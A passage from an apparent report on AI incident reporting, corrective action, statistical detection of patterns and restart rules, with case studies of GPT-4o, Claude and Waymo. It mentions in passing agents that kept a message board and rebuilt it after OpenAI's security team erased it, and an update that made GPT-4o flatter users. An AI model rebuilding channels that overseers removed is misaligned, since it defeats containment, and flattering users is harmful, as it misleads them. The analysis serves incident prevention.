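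The argument for protecting companies is that fear of liability discourages them from keeping evidence as well as from reporting. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, supports safe harbours for developers that take part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that they could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, which would give them a financial reason to report without punishing anyone for a particular incident.

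Legal protection for reporting could let a company injure someone, file a report and escape the consequences. Liability also prevents harm by giving companies a reason to be careful. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. Protection from liability for the harm itself could weaken the incentive to be careful, and it would take compensation away from victims who never agreed to it.

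A narrower rule would avoid most of this. Regulators could promise not to use a prompt and complete near-miss report as evidence against the company, but could still act on facts they find elsewhere. The promise would not cover deliberate violations, and people who were harmed could still sue. The aviation waiver works roughly this way, and the public loses little by it because a true near miss harms no one.

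The protection should also cover the engineers who notice a near miss. The aviation system collects reports directly from pilots and mechanics, who do not need their employer's permission. At OpenAI, what staff had noticed about the agents' message board did not reach the people running the response. If a company's lawyers decide what it reports, a safe harbour for the company does not help an engineer whose manager does not pass on a warning. A confidential channel to an agency with no power to punish would give that engineer another way to report. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it could run such a channel for AI, as NASA does for aviation. But federal agencies can waive only their own penalties, and a company would still face lawsuits from states such as California.

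## Turning reports into changes

An organisation that wants to learn from reports needs people whose job is to read them, decide what to change and check whether the change worked. In the Dutch municipality that de Troya and colleagues studied, staff may settle complaints one by one without anyone checking whether several share a cause.

### From a report to a corrective action

Suppose the doctor's report about the missed tumour reaches the hospital's safety team on the same morning as a complaint that the X-ray reader is slow. The team first sorts the reports by severity, giving more weight to the worst result a repeat could plausibly cause than to what happened this time. It also puts ongoing failures ahead of ones that have stopped.

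The reader keeps clearing films while the team investigates. If it clears 120 a day and misses a serious abnormality in one of every 1,000, it misses one about every eight days, so a three-week investigation would probably delay the diagnosis of two or three more patients. The team should therefore restrict the reader at once, for example by sending all smokers' films to a radiologist, and look for the cause afterwards. The team can easily undo the restriction if it proves too broad.

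The team then looks for similar reports. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that classify AI failures by harm from those that classify them by cause. A missed tumour and a missed rib fracture are different harms, but they may have the same cause if the decisive fact was on the request form both times. Two missed tumours may have different causes, such as a new scanner and an ignored smoking history. The team should record both harm and cause, because it needs the harm to set priorities and the cause to choose a repair.

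To find the cause, the team can rerun the film through the reader, changing one thing at a time. It also needs records of decisions, such as who approved the 99% threshold and on what evidence. It can then choose among five kinds of change.

| What changes | Example at the hospital | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Exclude long-term smokers | Hours | More films for radiologists |
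| Guard's threshold | Require 99.8% confidence instead of 99% | Hours | Refers many healthy people's films |
| Component | Install a reader that also uses the request form | Months | May fail in new ways |
| Fallback | Send referred films to a chest specialist | Weeks | Specialists are scarce |
| Decision to use AI | Return every film to radiologists | Days | The backlog returns |

A 2015 guide from the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American nonprofit, ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on people's memory. Changes to equipment or software that make the error difficult rank highest, and training, warnings and new policies rank lowest. By this standard, adding a condition to the guard is a much stronger action than emailing doctors a reminder to consider a patient's history.

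Checking that the change worked takes longer than people expect. Suppose the hospital's rereading of cleared films suggests that the reader used to miss six smokers' tumours a year. Finding none in the three months after the change would be weak evidence of success, because even without the change the team would expect only 1.5 misses in that time and have about a 22% chance of seeing none. Over six months, that chance falls to about 5%. The team can confirm much sooner that smokers' films are reaching a radiologist, which shows that the change took effect but not that the radiologists find the tumours.

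Finally, the team tells the doctor what it found and what it changed. She is well placed to notice if the problem returns, and people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

### Finding a pattern in pooled reports

A single report rarely shows whether a failure affects some people more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

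Suppose that customers who write in French make up 10% of the users of the insurer's assistant but file 20 of the first 100 reports. If they were no more likely than anyone else to file one, the expected number would be 10. The chance of 20 or more would be

P(20 or more) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 20 to 100

which is about 0.2%. The insurer has good reason to look at how its assistant handles French.

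However, the 0.2% is correct only if the insurer planned to check this one group once, after 100 reports. In practice it would probably check every week and stop when something looked alarming, which makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once has about a 19% chance if it is repeated on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches. Checking many groups also raises the risk. With 50 groups and a 0.2% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is almost 10%.

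Dai and colleagues adapt statistical tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. One of them works like a series of bets. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, with each new report, bets that the French-writing group's share is above 10%. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.9, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share is exactly 10%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches some number *N* is then at most 1 in *N*.

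After 20 reports from the group and 80 from others, the stake is 1.9²⁰ × 0.9⁸⁰, or about 82. The chance of ever getting that far by luck is at most 1 in 82, or 1.2%. This is weaker evidence than the 0.2% suggested, but still strong for a single group. If the insurer is watching 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, it has to wait until a stake reaches 290. With the group's share steady at 20%, this would take about 130 reports. If the insurer were watching only the French-writing group, a stake of 10 would be enough, which would take about 50 reports. Watching 29 groups instead of one therefore makes the wait about two and a half times as long. (The published version adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.)

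Unequal willingness to report is a harder problem, because more data does not solve it. The French-writing group files twice its share of reports. If its members report each bad experience 1.25 times as readily as the average user, they have bad experiences 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times as often. If they report twice as readily, they have bad experiences at the average rate. A more worrying case is a group that has failures twice as often but reports them half as readily, because it files exactly its share and the test does not flag it. Reports alone cannot show the insurer how readily each group reports, so it also has to review a random sample of conversations.

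Dai and colleagues replayed real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, dividing people into 29 groups by sex and age. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. That would have raised an alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before studies confirmed the higher risk in young men.

This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to pick it out from all the other complaints. The test also needs each group's share of users, which Dai and colleagues had to estimate for combinations of age and sex. This may be easier for AI systems if the groups are scanners or software versions, because an operator can count exactly how many films came from each scanner or how many conversations each version handled.

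### Phases of an incident type

Pooled reports may also show whether a type of failure is becoming more common, but only if somebody knows how much people use the system. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, take their approach from health agencies, which have to act on incomplete case counts. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

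1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has reported a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. *Rare occurrence*: cases appear now and then.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: cases grow faster than use of the system.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: cases settle at a high rate, and nothing has reduced them much.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: cases continue, but they are fewer and less severe for the amount of use.
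6. *Rare and mitigated*: controls work, though the risk remains.

Different phases call for different responses, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. An incident type can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign phases by computer, correcting for late reports, dividing by a measure of use and adjusting for media attention. They could check the result for self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report every collision. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The phases derived from the two sources agreed in about 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

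The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. The evidence against relying on press counts is strong, but the evidence that experts would do better is weak, because the researchers tested this by reading the press reports themselves and picking out events they presumably already knew about, such as Cruise's arrival in California and its departure in 2023. The approach is still useful because it makes people ask for a rate before they say that a problem is growing.

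### ChatGPT and Claude in 2025

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. The company watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The update was fully withdrawn about four days after its full release.

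Users' feedback helped cause this failure and later helped end it. Ratings went into training without anyone having to read the conversations, whereas posts on social media showed staff what the model had said, so they could recognise the problem. Ratings are useful for finding conversations that someone should read, but OpenAI's experience is a good reason not to let them change a component directly.

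OpenAI also acknowledged that none of its pre-release tests had measured flattery. It promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results look good. The second promise is more important, because OpenAI had released the update despite its expert testers' doubts.

Anthropic took longer to find its faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three errors in how the company ran its Claude models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, at first affecting 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic had introduced the other two errors on 25 August. One occasionally put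 Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other made some models choose the wrong words.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not connect them to that day's traffic change. It withdrew the change that caused the stray characters on 2 September and began fixing the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first error. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

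The main difficulty was grouping the reports. Users correctly reported that Claude had got worse, but there were three causes, with different symptoms on different hardware. Comparing groups might have helped if Anthropic had recorded which type of server produced each answer. For example, if 0.8% of answers came from the wrong servers and users complained about those twice as often as about other answers, the betting test would have needed about 1,000 complaints to flag them. A large service could collect that many quickly, but someone would have had to think of comparing server types.

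Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive, running them continuously on the systems customers use, and building tools to investigate complaints while protecting users' privacy. These changes should help with faults unrelated to routing.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The table shows what happened in 2026. The dates up to June come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the later ones come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety,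 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | A Waymo safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again |
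| June | | Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating 3,871 cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes, three of them on 5 November | Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closures |
| 9 November | Three more entered closed lanes | On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |

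Waymo responded quickly each time, but the failure kept coming back. The June remedy improved the component's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down near them. It also gave the company better ways to avoid planned closures and strengthened the fallback, in which remote staff assist a car that has entered a zone. A repair to only one of these parts might have been easier to dismiss as too narrow.

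The published counts don't show whether the June update helped. Waymo's account lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and it mentions others. The November recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are similar, but the fleet had grown, and neither document reports how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they passed. The update may have halved the error rate or done nothing, so nobody outside the company can tell which of Abraham and colleagues' phases the problem is in.

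Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the incidents and, according to Rivers, claims that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis may be less safe. But the figure is weak evidence about the danger to road workers, who rely on drivers to stay out of closed lanes. Waymo had already tried a narrower restriction on 6 November, and it failed within three days, so a complete stop was reasonable.

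### Who can stop a system, and what to check before it restarts

Waymo divides this authority between two groups. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving a day after the May incidents, while its Safety Board took until 8 June to decide on a recall. This division makes sense because a restriction is easy to reverse, so it should need less evidence. The people with this authority also need the information, which OpenAI's response leaders lacked before the Hugging Face breach.

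Regulators can impose changes on a company. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In April 2026, it adopted rules that also let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Most of these are parameters of a written domain of use, so the state can now narrow the domain without closing the whole service. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

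A stop order works only if somebody can carry it out. Abraham and colleagues contrast robotaxis, which a few companies control, with deepfake tools that people have copied thousands of times. Their measure of deepfake incidents fell after TikTok adopted a rule in August 2020, but not after later international declarations. Similarly, when a hospital downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, only the hospital can switch that copy off.

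The rule for restarting a component should be stricter than the rule for stopping it. The invented hospital could let any radiologist switch the reader off but allow only the safety team to switch it back on. California will keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways until the company provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The published conditions do not specify how much evidence is enough.

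Waymo needs to start by replaying the recorded incidents, but this tests only failures it already knows about. If the state wanted 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to pass about 3,000 closures without an error, or about 4,700 with one. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car. It should test at different types of closures, because the Phoenix cars missed signs and the Bay Area cars drove between cones.

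The operator also has to confirm that it has removed whatever caused the stop. OpenAI's security team erased the agents' message board by accident, and the agents soon rebuilt it. In the key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, verifying containment is therefore a separate step that comes before agents resume work.

Finally, somebody has to keep checking after the restart. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped school buses. The recall covered only software released between 20 August and 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was in place (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual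 traffic control*). If Waymo had published a target for school-bus violations along with the repair, it would have been easier to see within weeks that the repair was falling short.

### One root cause or several

When Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, it planned to wait until it had identified the root causes. Investigators looking for a root cause trace the chain of causes back from an event until they find something whose removal would have prevented it. Nancy Leveson objects that the stopping point is arbitrary. Investigators tend to stop at a faulty part or a person's mistake, leaving in place the conditions that allowed it, which can then cause a different accident. Investigators using her method, CAST, examine every level of control, from the component to managers and regulators, to find what should have prevented the hazard at each level and why it did not.

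The two approaches lead to different answers about Claude. The root cause of the first error was the routing, and correcting it ended that error. But the error affected users for a month because the evaluations were too weak, engineers could not see the relevant conversations, and nobody could link complaints to recent changes. Leveson's approach is clearly better for explaining why it lasted that long. The next fault will probably have a different technical cause, but it would go unnoticed for the same reasons if these weaknesses remained.

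There are good arguments for the narrower search, though. Engineers can test a technical cause by restoring the old setting and seeing whether the errors stop, but they cannot easily test a claim that management pressure contributed. A full analysis also takes weeks. It may produce so many recommendations that nobody carries them out, or spread responsibility so widely that nobody accepts it.

Hospitals have the most experience with root-cause analysis, and their results are disappointing. A 2017 review by Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues covered 302 such analyses from one American medical centre. The most common remedies were training, changes to procedures and reminders of existing policy, and the same types of event kept recurring. This is good evidence that root-cause analysis often leads to weak actions, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that a wider analysis would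 have done better.

A sensible compromise is to start with the narrow search when engineers can reproduce the failure, and to require the wider analysis if the failure was severe or returned after a repair. Waymo's failures at closed lanes would have qualified for the wider analysis in May, a month after the first incidents in Phoenix. Investigators would have asked who decided that the cars could return to freeways, on what evidence, and whether anyone had counted how many closures the cars passed safely.
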